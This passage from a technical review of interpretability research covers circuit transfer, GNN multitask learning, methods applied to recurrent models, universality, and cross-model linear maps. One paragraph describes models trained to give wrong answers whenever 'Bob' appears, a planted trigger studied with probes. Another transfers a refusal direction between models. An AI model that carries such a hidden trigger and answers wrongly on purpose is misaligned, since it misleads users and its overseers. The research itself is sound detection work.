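Even so, both tasks end with copying a word from the prompt, so some of the shared heads may only produce the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its own experiment. Attention heads chosen on symbolic problems also affected the model's answers to problems in ordinary language, but both kinds of problem needed a yes-or-no answer, so the experiment couldn't separate shared reasoning from shared handling of the answer. The same paper cites work from 2024 which found that the model still used the name circuit on reworded prompts, with some extra input connections. It warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

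### A transfer test on 136 pairs

Rai and colleagues tested much more systematically whether circuits transfer, and used tasks that differ far less. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter. For example, a sentence might involve three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on other variants of the same task. The shortfall when the circuit from variant $i$ handles variant $j$ is

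$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f$ is faithfulness, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the two circuits and $D_j$ is the test data for variant $j$. If variant $j$'s own circuit scores 0.90 and the borrowed one scores 0.60, the shortfall is 0.30. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than random variation in the test data could explain.

They tested 136 pairs across three language models:

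| Task | Variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with a name | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Naming the object in a box | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

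In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on additions of three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit found on additions of two didn't work for three. The model may use one mechanism for both and need more of it for the harder problems, so a one-way transfer doesn't necessarily mean that it uses two mechanisms. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence of different mechanisms.

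The totals also depend heavily on one task, the questions about boxes, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Among the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way. Because the pass mark depends on random variation, a small but consistent shortfall counts as a failure, just as a large one does. The failures therefore show that circuits are often incomplete outside the data they came from, but they don't show how often the model switches to a different method.

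Overlap was a poor guide to which circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer at all. Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's connections. Two random circuits of that size would have a similarity of only about 0.03, so even the pairs that didn't transfer overlapped far more than expected by chance. This is a reason for caution about the seven-algorithm GNN, where overlap is the only evidence for a shared mechanism.

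### What "the circuit for a task" means

If a circuit found on one kind of question fails on another kind, it is a circuit only for the examples used to find it, and calling it "the circuit for the task" claims too much. Researchers can avoid this by stating which examples they used and testing the circuit on variants before giving it a general name.

A circuit found on a wide mixture of examples isn't a complete solution, because it may combine several mechanisms, as in the earlier mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. The circuit from that mixture shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. Yet neither single-task circuit worked on the other task.

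Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each one before looking for circuits. For the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions, this mostly separated the two variants without using variant labels. The circuits from the groups then clearly matched different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the remaining pairs, grouping was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random. Grouping can suggest where a model changes its method, but a transfer test is still needed to confirm it.

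The same caution applies to GNNs. He et al. averaged their scores over 128 graphs for each task. Even on small graphs, the network gets depth-first search right for only about 70% of nodes. It might use one procedure on graphs with few branches and another on the rest, and a circuit averaged over both would not show this.

### Learning many algorithms at once

Researchers asked whether GNNs can transfer *skill* between algorithms well before anyone looked for shared circuits. Skill transfers if training on one task improves performance on another, while an explanation transfers if what someone learned about how the network does one task correctly predicts how it does another. Either can happen without the other. Two networks trained separately could learn the same mechanism without either helping the other to learn, and joint training could improve performance on two tasks that end up with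 different circuits.

Xhonneux, Deac and colleagues (2021), in *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?*, tried to help a network learn an algorithm from its final answers alone by using a related algorithm whose intermediate steps were available. They paired Dijkstra with Prim. They also paired the *most reliable path*, which multiplies the probabilities along a route, with the *widest path*, which depends on a route's narrowest edge. The networks trained on graphs of 20 nodes. The table shows how often the more flexible of two designs chose the wrong previous node on graphs of 100:

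| Training | Dijkstra, helped by Prim | Most reliable path, helped by widest path |
|---|---|---|
| Target algorithm alone | 38.8% | 76.0% |
| Processor trained on the helper, then frozen | 89.5% | 67.2% |
| Processor trained on the helper, then trained further | 96.2% | 77.4% |
| Frozen processor plus a new one | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| Both algorithms together | 28.2% | 26.7% |

Reusing a trained processor helped little and often did harm, while training on both algorithms together greatly improved results on the most-reliable-path problem. The gain for Dijkstra is less certain because results varied widely between types of graph, and the simpler design made fewer errors when it learned Dijkstra alone (19.4%) than when it also learned Prim (30.3%).

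Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that good weights for one algorithm aren't necessarily close to good weights for a similar one, so the weights learned for the first can be a bad starting point for learning the second. Joint training avoids this by searching for weights that suit both from the beginning. As an alternative explanation, they mention that a frozen processor might fail because the new input layer never learns to supply information in a form the processor can use.

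*A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) extended joint training to all 30 algorithms in the CLRS benchmark, including sorting, string matching and geometry. One shared processor performed about as well on average as 30 networks trained separately, and better on several tasks. However, a *gate* that lets a node keep its old values helped the separate networks but made the shared one worse. Splitting long computations into short pieces during training improved the shared network's average but made it worse at Bellman-Ford. We therefore shouldn't assume that a shared network handles an algorithm in the same way as one trained on that algorithm alone, though the study measured accuracy and did not examine the mechanisms.

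Sharing one network across all tasks can also lower performance on some of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning*, found that training one ordinary message-passing network on 12 algorithms lowered its score on depth-first search from 38.7% to 29.7% and on bridges from 82.6% to 69.3%. Its score on topological sorting rose from 66.0% to 71.3%. They attribute the losses to conflicts between the algorithms' intermediate steps. In their training graphs, breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford had the same step-by-step labels 75% of the time, while depth-first search matched each of them only 30% of the time.

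Li and colleagues' solution is a network in which many algorithms share the early layers and the later layers branch. They choose which algorithms share a branch by estimating how well each one would do if trained with various others. With a stronger base network, this design scored 3.7% higher on average than a single shared network. Sharing early layers is consistent with the tokenized graph transformer described earlier, where different tasks had an early stage in common.

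The branches only partly match the circuit overlap that He and colleagues found. Both studies group Dijkstra with Prim. But Li and colleagues' method groups Bellman-Ford with breadth-first search, which has similar steps, whereas He and colleagues found that Bellman-Ford's circuit was close to that of Dijkstra, which produces the same answers. The networks and training differ, so the disagreement has several possible causes. Still, it shows that algorithms that train well together need not have the most similar circuits.

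Shared circuits may explain why joint training helps, as He and colleagues suggest. They don't report running one algorithm's circuit on another algorithm's inputs, the test Rai and colleagues applied to language models. Their seven tasks form 21 pairs, so the experiment would be small. If the circuit for Dijkstra's algorithm also reproduced the network's answers for Prim's, including its mistakes, that would be good evidence of a shared procedure. If it failed despite the strong overlap, the two tasks would probably share only some parts, such as the connections that read edge lengths.

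## Do findings and tools carry over to other architectures and subject areas?

Methods carry over to other architectures more easily than findings do, although researchers usually have to adapt the methods. Findings carry over in part. For example, two language models may rely on the same concepts but process them in different layers. Reusing a fitted tool, such as a probe, on another network usually requires a translation between the two networks, and that translation works only on the kind of text it was fitted on. Almost all of this evidence comes from comparing general language models with one another.

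*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research in the field covers only convolutional networks for images and two families of transformer for text. The paper treats whether the methods work on other architectures and whether the conclusions hold there as separate open questions.

### Methods on recurrent language models

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models that don't use the usual attention. They keep a state of fixed size and update it after each token, whereas a transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token and can look back at any of them. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods on these models that Belrose and other researchers had developed for transformers.

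The first was steering. In both kinds of model, each layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. To make a steering vector, researchers average the residual stream over examples that show some behaviour $z$ and subtract the average over examples that don't:

$$\vec{v}_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \neg z]$$

Adding a steering vector at layer $\ell$ should make the target behaviour more likely. Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and some behaviours, such as flattering the user, hardly changed in either model.

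The researchers also made steering vectors for the state, because they had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer when all information from earlier text has to pass through it. In one demonstration, they took RWKV's state after an instruction to write in French and subtracted its state after an instruction to write in English. Adding half of the difference just before the reply made the model write its story in French. But steering the state and the residual stream together worked only slightly better than steering one of them, probably because changing the residual stream already alters the state.

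The second method, the *tuned lens*, shows what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A small fitted function adjusts that layer's activations, and the model's own output layer turns them into a prediction. As in transformers, the predictions improved with depth. But Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, so the lens returned the input token in the earliest layers. An investigator who didn't know about the shared matrix might think that Mamba begins by predicting that the input token will repeat.

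For the third, Paulo and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes to easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead, which the models answered correctly. On hard questions with "Bob", the probes still picked out the correct answer with an AUC above 0.7.

All three methods need only a residual stream, which recurrent models also have. Methods that examine attention heads need more adaptation. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, calculate a substitute for attention from Mamba's recurrence. In a simplified version with one number as the state, the state $h_t$ and output $y_t$ at token $t$ are

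$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + b\,x_t, \qquad y_t = c\,h_t$$

Replacing $h_{t-1}$ with its own formula, and so on back to the first token, gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \leq t} c\,a^{t-s}\,b\; x_s$$

The factor $c\,a^{t-s}\,b$ is the influence of token $s$ on token $t$, so it resembles an attention weight. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ and $c$ are 1, the current token and the two before it have influences of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. In Mamba, $a$, $b$ and $c$ all depend on the tokens. The influences fade with distance and, unlike attention weights, don't have to add up to 1.

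Mohan and colleagues average these influences and use the averages to combine a layer's hidden states into one vector. This vector summarises the layer but doesn't isolate a part with one function, such as an attention head that copies a name. They then searched one Mamba layer for its sensitive parts and kept 668 of 768 candidates, which barely narrows down the mechanism.

Patching causes a different problem in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that changing an activation can also change which subnetworks later layers use, and that it is hard to separate the effect of the new activation from the effect of the new route. A similar switch can happen in a GNN that takes minimums. Suppose a graph has edges s–a of length 4, s–b of length 1 and b–a of length 2, and we change b's distance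 from s from 1 to 5. Node a's distance rises from 3 to 4 instead of 7, because the minimum switches to the direct edge. This switch is part of the algorithm, so an investigator would want to include its effect.

A method can also work badly on a new network without any obvious error. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested attribution patching, the fast estimate that uses gradients, on five small transformers after training. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects of components ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and was negative for three of the five. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, it was 0.05. The estimates probably fail because gradients are close to zero at the end of training. If the loss is $(z-2)^2$ and $z$ is already 2, the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of moving $z$ to 0 is also 0, but the move raises the loss by 4.

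Averaging the gradient along the path between the two values raised the correlations to more than 0.9995 in the small transformers and 0.98 in Pythia. High correlations are expected here because McCann changed one component at a time, which makes the average equal the true effect apart from approximation error along the path. McCann and colleagues also averaged gradients in their GNN, but they changed all the inputs together, so the same guarantee doesn't apply to their scores for individual connections.

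### The universality hypothesis

The *universality hypothesis* is the claim that different neural networks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, we can learn a lot about other networks by explaining one. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar. For example, the clock and pizza procedures for modular addition count as the same algorithm at one level of description and as different algorithms at another. Researchers in 2026 tested the hypothesis with several measures of similarity and got different answers.

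*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two language models for code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust. Programming languages suit such a test because their grammar provides a list of concepts in advance.

For each concept, Wilam wrote two kinds of prompt. For the "for" loop, one kind contained a loop while everything else varied. The other contained the word "for" only in places where it doesn't start a loop, such as comments and variable names. If $A$ is the set of neurons active in all prompts of the first kind and $B$ the same for the second, the *concept fraction* is

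$$\frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

If $A$ has 200 neurons and 150 of them are also in $B$, the fraction of neurons that respond to the loop rather than to the word is 0.25.

The two models ranked the concepts similarly. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. In both models, the fractions were also two to three times as high for Rust concepts as for Python concepts. But for both languages, the fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that a list of important concepts from one model is a reasonable starting point for another, but that researchers have to find the right layer to probe or patch in each model.

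Some of this agreement may come from the languages themselves. Wilam notes that the fraction depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, and "for" is equally ambiguous for both models. Giving the same prompts to an untrained network would show how much of the ranking appears without learning. The difference in layers is also hard to interpret. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5 or below -0.5, which included nearly every neuron in Qwen's late layers. Models whose activations grow at different rates could therefore peak in different layers even if they process the concepts in a similar order. With only two models, we also can't tell whether architecture, training data or chance caused the difference.

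### Similar before the decision, different after it

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Their main comparison covers 14 of the models, which form 91 pairs.

They measured similarity with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per problem and the average row subtracted. Then

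$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\, \|Y^\top Y\|_F} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is large if the first model represents problems $i$ and $j$ similarly, and $L_{ij}$ is the same for the second model. CKA therefore measures whether two models find the same problems alike. It ignores the direction of the activations. If one model represents two problems as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the other represents them as (0, 1) and (0, −1), their CKA is 1.

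Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the first one where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They call this point the decision. The average CKA was 0.875 before the decision and 0.274 after it, and they conclude that the models encode problems in similar ways but reason about them differently.

The first of these numbers is weak evidence that the models learned the same thing. In a control, pairs of models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs, so a high CKA can come from the architecture and inputs alone. The drop after the decision is more informative, but the dividing line is questionable because a probe might detect that a problem is hard long before the model has chosen an answer.

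They also tested whether models share information about correctness. When a probe fitted to one model predicted whether another would answer correctly, it was right 66% of the time, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the activations the probes relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the test. So the little information the models shared seems to have had little effect on their answers.

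Overall, models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), but in mathematics they were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). After seeing this result, Usama and Chang suggested that arithmetic has few correct procedures, so successful models have to resemble one another. Networks that solve graph problems might converge for the same reason, but a well-defined task doesn't guarantee it, since the transformers described earlier found several different ways to search a graph.

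### Five per cent of features

Mohan and colleagues compared Mamba with GPT-2, a transformer of about the same size. They report an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of 0.23, with only 5% of features transferable between the two models. They conclude that features which look alike often encode different information.

This is the most direct result about two architectures, but it comes from the weakest of the four studies. The figures appear in an appendix, without definitions of "transferable" or the two similarity scores next to them. If the test applied one model's features unchanged to the other's activations, the number would probably be low even if the two mechanisms were identical, because the models could store the same information in different directions. The models were also trained on different data, so architecture may not be the only cause of the low number.

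### Features that match after a rotation

McCann shows how much a difference in direction can matter. Suppose one network stores a feature in the direction (1, 0), and another stores the same feature rotated by 90 degrees, in the direction (0, 1). A probe that reads the first number works perfectly on the first network but always gets 0 from this feature in the second. The two networks can still give the same answers, because every layer of a transformer reads the residual stream through a matrix, and these matrices can undo the rotation.

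McCann trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small transformers that track nested brackets, and on nine copies of Pythia-70m with different random starting points. Researchers usually compare two SAEs by matching each feature's direction with the most similar one in the other SAE and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions. In Pythia the cosine averaged 0.91 to 0.93, which looks like strong evidence for universality.

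A more practical test is whether an SAE fitted to one network can reconstruct another's activations. The score is the *explained variance*:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\sum \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of the activations $h$, and $\bar{h}$ is their average. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always using the average scores 0. Between networks, the score was negative at every internal point that McCann tested.

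The remedy was to find the rotation that best aligns the two networks. If the rows of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are their activations on the same text, this is

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \|X_2 R - X_1\|_F$$

When the second network's activations were rotated by $R$, the first network's SAE scored within 0.025 of its score on its own network. The rotations were as large as random ones. A random rotation in $d$ dimensions has an expected distance from the identity, $\|R - I\|_F$, of about $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 32 for Pythia's 512 dimensions. The measured value was within 0.1% of that.

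The high cosines are puzzling, though. A feature's direction lies in the same space as the activations, so a random rotation should move it too. Among a few thousand random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random values, with their directions moving little during training. The high cosines would then reflect that shared starting point rather than what the networks learned. The reconstruction test doesn't have this problem.

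McCann compared networks of the same architecture, so the result doesn't show that a transformer and a recurrent model also differ by just a rotation. Not every network can be rotated freely either, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons before it generally changes the network's output, while swapping or rescaling them need not. He and colleagues retrained their shortest-path GNN and found the same mechanism in different hidden neurons. Matching neurons one to one might therefore be enough to reuse a probe there, which is simpler than fitting a rotation. This may be an advantage of such small networks, although it comes from their layers, and transformers contain similar ones.

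### Carrying a direction to another model

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested fitted tools across 11 language models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. Each model was paired with every other in both directions, which gives 110 pairs. Because the models' vectors have different lengths, a rotation isn't enough, and the researchers fitted a more general linear map:

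$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations on the same prompts, again with the average subtracted, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the map from relying on tiny variations. Fitting the map requires no labels. A direction $r$ from the first model becomes $rW$ in the second.

They carried over three tools. One was a *refusal direction*, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. Another was a direction that scores possible answers to a question by how likely they are to be correct, and the third was a probe for whether a film review is positive. The measure of success is

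$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the result without any tool and $E_{\text{native}}$ the result with the second model's own tool. If a model normally refuses no harmless requests, refuses 80% with its own direction and 40% with a carried one, the recovery is 50%.

The results depended mostly on the prompts used to fit the map:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal, recovery | Science answers, recovery | Truthful answers, recovery | Reviews, accuracy |
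|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts like the tool's from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same, plus prompts from the tool's own task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The target models' own probes classified 89.5% of the reviews correctly. Using 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough for the carried direction to recover 102% of the refusal effect. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the effect clearly depended on the particular direction carried over. It made little difference whether the two models came from the same family or how large they were.

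The refusal result is also evidence about whether findings carry over, because adding the direction changes what the model does. It is consistent with Usama and Chang's finding that shared information about correctness had little effect on answers. Armstrong and colleagues used their correctness direction only to score answers and didn't test whether the models rely on it.

The refusal direction transferred between models better than the depth at which it works. For ten of the models, the researchers used the direction halfway through the layers. In Qwen2.5-72B, even the model's own direction had no effect at that depth and worked only three quarters of the way through.

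### Why a map fails on a new subject

A map can transfer a direction only if the prompts used to fit the map vary along that direction. If the first model's activations on those prompts have a total squared variation of $v$ along an axis, the map keeps a share $v/(v + \lambda)$ of any tool on that axis. With $\lambda = 1$, the map keeps 99% of the tool when $v = 99$ and 20% when $v = 0.25$. School mathematics prompts hardly vary in harmfulness, so a map fitted to them loses nearly all of the refusal direction.

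Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a *coverage score*, the share of the tool's length that survives:

$$c = \frac{\|r\,S\|}{\|r\|}, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X$$

Computing the score $c$ requires no labels and no test of the transferred tool. The refusal direction recovered 99% of its effect on average when $c$ was at least 0.95, and 4% when $c$ was below 0.8. For a fixed set of prompts, though, the score didn't predict which pairs of models would work best together.

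Coverage also matters when the subject changes, because a map can't extrapolate to a domain it hasn't covered. Armstrong and colleagues fitted each map to one of nine domains and measured $R^2$, which is calculated like explained variance. It was 0.48 on new prompts from the same domain but −1.94 on the other eight. A map fitted to all nine did about as well on each (0.47) as the specialised maps did on their own domains, so the models do correspond in each domain. A map fitted to only eight scored −0.62 on the ninth.

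Fitting a map to text from the right subject isn't always enough. The map fitted to the ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the gain on the science test, even though 600 of those questions came from that test. Those 600 prompts contained only questions, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer.

Transferring a tool to another model doesn't always save work. Researchers can build a refusal direction directly in the second model from the same 32 prompts, and that direction recovers 97%. Transfer did help with reviews, where a probe carried over using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built from 10 labelled reviews.

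SAEs should have a similar weakness when the subject changes, since they also learn from a particular set of activations. Mohan and colleagues may have encountered this problem. They found that Mamba's circuits behaved fairly consistently across different kinds of ordinary text, with scores of 0.7 to 0.8, but much less consistently on code, with a score of 0.45. They take this to mean that Mamba needs specialised circuits for code. But they trained their SAEs on Wikipedia text, so the drop could come from the SAEs instead of Mamba. Training another SAE on code and comparing how well both reconstruct Mamba's activations on code would help separate the two explanations.

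### From a graph network to a transformer

None of these studies compares a specialised network with a general one. Mamba and transformers have different architectures, but both have few built-in assumptions about the problem beyond the order of the tokens. Armstrong and colleagues tested only single directions in transformers, and they say SAE features and circuits may need a different kind of map.

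Their method does suggest a way to test whether a probe for distance carries over from a shortest-path GNN to a transformer that reads the graph as text. The test would give both networks the same graphs and fit a map from each node's vector in the GNN to the transformer's vector at that node's last mention. The graphs would have to cover a wide range of distances, or the map would not preserve the direction that encodes distance. If the probe carries over, adding its mapped direction to a node's vector in the transformer should change the transformer's answers as if that node were further away.

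This could fail if the two networks store different information. The mathematics behind the coverage score assumes that one network's activations are roughly a linear function of the other's. If, for example, the GNN stores provisional distances and the transformer stores sets of reachable nodes, no linear map will turn one into the other, whatever graphs are used to fit it. A failure despite good coverage would be evidence that the networks work differently, as long as the map had been given the right tokens and layer.

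### A graph network connected to a language model

Researchers can train a correspondence between a graph neural network (GNN) and a transformer instead of looking for an existing one. In *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues (2024) connected a small transformer to a GNN that had already learned the 30 algorithms in the CLRS benchmark. The combined model, TransNAR, receives each problem twice, as text for the transformer and as a graph for the GNN.

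The transformer has extra attention layers between its usual ones, which let each token collect information from the GNN's nodes. These layers work like self-attention, except that each token takes a weighted sum of the node vectors instead of the other tokens' vectors. A similar step collects information from the edges. Training changes the transformer's weights, including those of the extra layers, but not the GNN's. The GNN receives no information from the transformer.

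Bounsi and colleagues trained the model on problems of sizes 4 to 8 and size 12, and tested it on sizes 10, 12 and 14. On the larger problems, it scored over 20 percentage points higher than the transformer alone for several families of algorithms. It also did better on most tasks, whether or not the transformer had first learned from ordinary text.

Connecting the GNN to the transformer doesn't make the GNN harder to interpret. Given the same graph, it computes exactly what it did before, so any correct explanation of it remains correct. But this GNN wasn't especially easy to interpret to begin with. It is much more like the network that learned seven algorithms at once than the one with ten connections, and it lets every node receive messages from every other node, both on its own and as part of TransNAR.

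Higher scores don't show whether the GNN accounts for the combined model's answers. The transformer still has the whole problem as text and could solve some tasks on its own. It could also use the GNN for something much simpler than the algorithm. An answer of the wrong length scores zero, and the plain transformer often made this mistake on unfamiliar sizes. A transformer could avoid it by getting just the number of nodes from the GNN. Bounsi and colleagues found that TransNAR gave answers in the right form considerably more often, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with executing algorithms. The size comparison also favours TransNAR, because size 14 was new to the transformer but not to the GNN, which had trained on problems of up to size 16.

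Giving the GNN a different graph from the one in the text would directly test which of the two TransNAR's answer comes from. In the graph from the beginning, the shortest route from A to D goes through B and C. The text would stay the same, but the GNN would receive a version where the edge C–D has length 10 instead of 1, so the best route goes directly from B to D. If TransNAR still outputs C as the node before D, its answer came from the text. If it outputs B, its answer came from the GNN, and an explanation of the GNN would cover the most important step. Connecting the transformer to an untrained GNN would show how much of the gain comes from simple information such as the number of nodes.

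Even if TransNAR passed the swap test, researchers would still need to explain the connection between its GNN and its transformer. The transformer receives the GNN's vectors through learned matrices, and its later layers can combine them with information from the text. Bounsi and colleagues compare the GNN to an internal tool. An external tool, such as a program that runs Bellman-Ford, would be easier to check because its input and output would appear in the text. TransNAR also needs someone to supply the problem as a graph, and anyone who can do that could run the program instead.
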